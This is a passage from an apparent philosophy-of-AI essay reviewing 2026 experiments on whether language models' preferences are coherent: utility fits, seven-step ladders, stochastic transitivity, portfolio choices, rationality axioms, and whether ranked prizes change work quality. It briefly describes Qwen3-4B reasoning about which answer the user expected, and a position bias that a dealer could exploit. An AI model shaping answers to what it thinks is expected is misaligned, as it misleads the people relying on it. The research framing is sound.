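Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the method allows for noise. It treats each choice as if the model added a random amount to the utility of each outcome and picked the higher total. Suppose A's utility is one unit above B's, and B's is one unit above C's. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of one unit, the model should choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time and A over C 98% of the time. If models had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or if their answers to some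 questions had not helped predict their answers to others, that would have counted against coherence.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences were transitive and stable when the questions were repeated. They also claimed that larger and more capable models are more coherent.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and government policies. In the first three domains, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 people from a certain country or 60 giant pandas. They fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% in the worst of 28 fits. Guessing would have been right about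 half the time.

In three of those domains, a model that simply preferred more lives to fewer would be easy to predict. Policies involve no such numbers, yet the fits did almost as well on them, with an average of 92.1%. An interpreter could explain away the remaining errors by counting an outcome as a different one depending on the alternative offered with it, as we did with Herb's shares, but that wouldn't help her predict any pair she hadn't already seen.

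### Ladders of better and worse versions

Ajayi and colleagues suspected that a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For each outcome they took from Mazeika's list, they identified a property that made it more or less worth choosing. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions, which formed a seven-step ladder with the original. As a made-up example, a right to criticize the government might range from permission to complain about the local council to legal protection for all peaceful dissent. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model, GPT-5.5, had checked them.

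The model then chose between each step and each of the same 30 comparison outcomes 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time. Moving up a ladder should never make the model less likely to choose the step over a given comparison outcome, so any fall in that likelihood counted against coherence.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the ladder comparisons had no falls. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. The highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, meaning it writes out its thinking before it answers.

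The models seemed able to tell which steps were better, since they picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average. A model might therefore choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over a comparison outcome, and the comparison outcome over step 5, which is the same kind of circle as the fruit trader's.

However, a model can fail this test without having circular preferences. If it chooses step 4 over the comparison outcome 90% of the time and step 5 only 80% of the time, it fails but still favours both steps. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the ladders revealed circular preferences. Results were also better on looser measures. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fit.

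The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignored the ladder and always chose the comparison outcome would never show a fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the flattest average curves and, with reasoning on, the smallest share of comparisons in which its choices significantly tracked the steps (58%). Its high score may partly reflect cases in which moving up the ladder did not change its choice. That can be coherent, since someone may prefer saving a life to any version of a right to complain, but it is weaker evidence of coherence than a steadily rising curve.

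To restore coherence, an interpreter might say that a model dislikes something about the higher steps, perhaps because it thinks very broad protection for dissent would lead to disorder. But then it should also reject the higher steps when it compares them directly with the lower ones, and it usually doesn't. The interpreter would have to count "step 5 when the alternative is a cleaner river" and "step 5 when the alternative is step 4" as different outcomes. That would remove the circle, but she would also lose most of her ability to predict the next choice.

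The failures also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the comparisons about life and species, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, and people disagree more about religion than about whether to save lives.

### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. If a model has a single set of utilities, and the noise affects every outcome independently and in the same way, its choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

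If P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two.

In the earlier example, A beat B 84% of the time, and B beat C 84% of the time. The condition therefore required A to beat C at least 84% of the time, and the actual figure was 98%. The fall from 90% to 80% on the ladder violates the condition even though it creates no circle of preferences.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models with publicly available parameters) on four tasks. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two American cities had the larger population, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The researchers used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and gave the items random labels.

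They then calculated how many violations a single noisy ranking would be expected to produce by chance. In nearly all cases they found significantly more, which counts against coherence. When they looked at one wording and one order at a time, they found significant violations for every model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

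A model that gives circular answers to factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, has confused beliefs, and we can't infer anything about what it wants from those answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, sometimes treated Denver as the third-largest city on the list and sometimes as the 41st. Confused beliefs might also explain some of the circular answers to the moral dilemmas, if a model is unsure what follows from a choice. An interpretationist attributes beliefs and preferences together, so she has to decide whether circular answers come from the model's beliefs or its preferences.

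Chawla and colleagues proposed that each model contains several transitive rankings, and that different answers may come from different rankings. They compared a language model to a parliament. This is much like Bales's example of three company directors, who each had a transitive ranking but whose votes as a board went in a circle. The number of rankings that mattered ranged from one to nearly five, depending on the model and task. When the researchers applied the same analysis to people's choices in the moral dilemmas, they found three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

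With enough rankings, we could fit almost any set of answers. Stating five rankings of 50 items takes about 1,070 bits, not much less than the 1,225 bits needed to list one answer for every pair. So it matters that Chawla and colleagues also tested their model on pairs they had left out. In most cases it predicted these at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

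The added rankings don't explain everything, though. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, yet its answers to these questions also contained more violations than a single noisy ranking should produce. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together, and have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

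A gap in a model's preferences could also produce violations. Suppose a machine always chooses the Fabergé egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but picks at random between the wedding album and either of these. Then P(egg and dollar over egg) = 1 and P(egg over album) = ½, so strong stochastic transitivity requires P(egg and dollar over album) to be 1, but it is only ½. The machine violates the condition because its preferences are incomplete, even though they aren't circular.

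A dealer may be able to exploit a model even if it contains several coherent rankings. Suppose a machine draws one of the three directors' rankings at random each time someone offers it a trade. Since two of the three directors favour each trade in the loop, the machine will accept each offer with probability 2/3. The dealer can repeat any offer it refuses, so he needs an average of 4.5 offers to collect three pence. An interpreter can explain these losses by attributing three coherent rankings to the machine, but its owner still needs to worry about them.

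### Portfolios, positions and irrelevant options

An AI agent that manages money is a more obvious target for a dealer than one that judges jokes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first.

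Every model's choices favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one worse in both respects. Buchanan and Foster also tested transitivity on chains of three portfolios. Four of the models never violated it, while the worst, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so on about one chain in seven. Every model was risk-averse, but to such different degrees that the same client might get quite different portfolios from different models.

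The models did much worse on two other tests. When Buchanan and Foster offered a model two identical portfolios labelled A and B, it should have chosen each letter half the time. On a scale from 0 (the model always chooses the same letter) to 1 (it is equally likely to choose either), seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02. Most of the open-weight models favoured whichever option came first.

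Buchanan and Foster corrected for this before they tested transitivity. Suppose a model's internal score for portfolio X is 1 point above its score for Y, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 2 points. If X comes first, X wins by 3 points. If Y comes first, Y wins by 1. Averaging the two presentations gives

(3 − 1) / 2 = 1,

so the corrected result is that the model prefers X by 1 point. That is a reasonable way to find out what the model makes of the portfolios themselves. But it also removes an inconsistency from the data before anyone checks for inconsistencies, much as Davidson's scoring rule did in 1957. The uncorrected model takes whichever portfolio comes first.

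Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has little economic effect, because it decides the choice only when the options are identical or nearly so. But a money pump can work with nearly identical options. A dealer who wrote the offers could list Y first when the model holds X, and X first when it holds Y, and charge a penny for each swap. Buchanan and Foster's experiment didn't include payments for swaps, so we don't know whether the models would have paid.

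An interpreter can restore coherence here by treating position as part of the outcome, so that "X, listed first" differs from "X, listed second". This redescription is much more useful than the one we gave for Herb's shares, because "add 2 points for being listed first" is a short rule that applies to every new pair and improves predictions of the model's choices. A dealer could also use the rule to decide how to write the offers.

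In the other difficult test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the two already on offer. Under a requirement they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this shouldn't change the odds between the original two. The requirement is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12, where 1 means no change. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15, for example from 30 to 1 in favour of one portfolio to 2 to 1. The model would still favour the same portfolio, so this result counts against fixed utilities with fixed noise but doesn't show that the model violates any of the four axioms.

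In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in reverse order and counted a violation if the answer changed or the model said it couldn't decide. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.

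The continuity test was a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p raised from 0 to 100% in small steps. A coherent model should switch exactly once, from the certain $20 to the gamble. The independence test mixed each of two options with the same third option. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

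Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But in the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues had told the models to maximize their monetary gain. The gamble then has the higher expected payoff whenever

30p + 10(1 − p) > 20,

that is, whenever p is above 50%. A model that switches back and forth has made mistakes in pursuing a goal that someone gave it. We can call them mistakes with some confidence because we know the goal, but we learn little about what the model would prefer if nobody had told it what to want.

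It can be hard to tell what preference a model's answer reveals. When the small model Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, it eventually chose $30. In its written reasoning, it had first said that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, and had gone back and forth over which answer the user expected. We could attribute to it a preference for more money or a preference for giving the expected answer. To tell these apart, an experimenter could hint that the expected answer was $20. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act angry, it answered that it was indifferent. Prompts of this kind lowered the models' scores on the axioms somewhat, and to interpret the models as coherent anyway, we would have to let their preferences vary with the mood they were asked to adopt.

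### Capability and coherence

If more capable models were steadily more coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues claimed, we could expect advanced AI to come close to satisfying the axioms. The ladder experiment doesn't support this. Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, and these are the shares of comparisons without a fall:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
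| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and they suspect that this training may make the smaller models more coherent. Their results don't quite contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a larger model could be easier to fit on a fixed list of outcomes without being more consistent when someone varies the outcomes.

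Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, which agrees with what Tak and colleagues found. But GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when Ajayi and colleagues switched its reasoning on.

We can learn little about this kind of coherence from measures of what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this figure at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. A model can't finish such a task if it keeps undoing its own work, so it must be fairly consistent in pursuing the goal of each task. But METR sets that goal and grades each task separately, without comparing the model's choices across tasks, so a model could pass every task and still have the fruit trader's circular preferences. None of the coherence experiments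 described here included Mythos Preview.

Developers can also train models towards particular preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk chosen in advance, one close to neutral and one more cautious, and the model's choices then closely matched the targets. A forecaster would predict such a model's investments better from the preferences its developers trained it to have than from its capabilities.

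### A ranking that doesn't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to test whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told it that each piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. In one version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges then compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

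Across 8,400 pairs, the judges favoured the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, not significantly different from chance. No model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help.

The same judges could detect other differences:

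| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges favoured the first |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to perform well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A prize for a harmful cause, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognize it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that a model has any motivation to bring about what it prefers.

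This result casts doubt on the claim that a model which chooses to save 1,000 people over 60 pandas wants to save the people. It doesn't count against the coherence of the models' choices, because the axioms apply to choices between the listed outcomes, and the utilities still predict those choices.

An interpretationist could defend that claim by changing the beliefs she attributes. Working harder for a prize makes sense only if

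(extra chance of winning) × (value of the prize) > cost of the effort.

If the model takes the sponsor to be fictional, the left side is zero however much it wants to save lives. The models did worse work when the prize would go to a harmful cause, which is some evidence against this defence, because the difference would be odd if they believed that no prize was real. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so the harmful wording alone might have made their work worse. An experimenter could test the defence by giving a model good evidence that the prize was real.

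She might also say that a model always performs as well as it can, whatever the prize. We can rule this out, because pleading with the model improved its work.

A simpler account is that the model judges one outcome to be better than another but has no desire to bring it about. Someone might sincerely rank ten charities in a survey and never give money to any of them. We would say they have opinions about charities, and we could predict how they would advise a friend. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) that fits this account fairly well. In that study, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

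An interpretationist wouldn't say that the model really has a desire and fails to act on it, because a desire is supposed to explain behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. If attributing a desire to save lives helps us predict only what a model will say when asked to compare outcomes, we can predict the same answers by attributing an opinion, which doesn't lead us to expect the model to work harder.

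Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses a similar question from the philosophy of mind. They argue that beliefs and desires require internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have the internal states. For example, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

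They are less sure about dispositions to act, which they think depend crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. The experiments on coherence also support caution. If the order of two options or the mood in a prompt changes what a model chooses, an interpreter has to say which of its choices, if any, reflect what it wants.

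The competition results do suggest a possible, more stable desire. Suppose a model wants to produce the kind of work requested in the prompt, unless that work would help with something harmful. A plea to perform well and the description "world-class" are both requests for better work, while a prize is only a consequence of winning. This desire would explain all four rows of the table, and it fits Qwen3-4B's attempts to work out which answer the user expected. But this is an explanation after the fact, so it needs testing on new cases. It predicts, for instance, that a plea would improve a model's work about as much whether the model ranks the prize low or high.

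Zhou and Ackerman also infer that preferences which seem misaligned with human values are not necessarily a safety concern. Whether they are depends on what people use the model for. If a hospital asked a model which of two patients to treat first and followed its answer, a bias against people of a certain nationality could lead to a patient's death, whether or not the model would write a better essay to save that patient.
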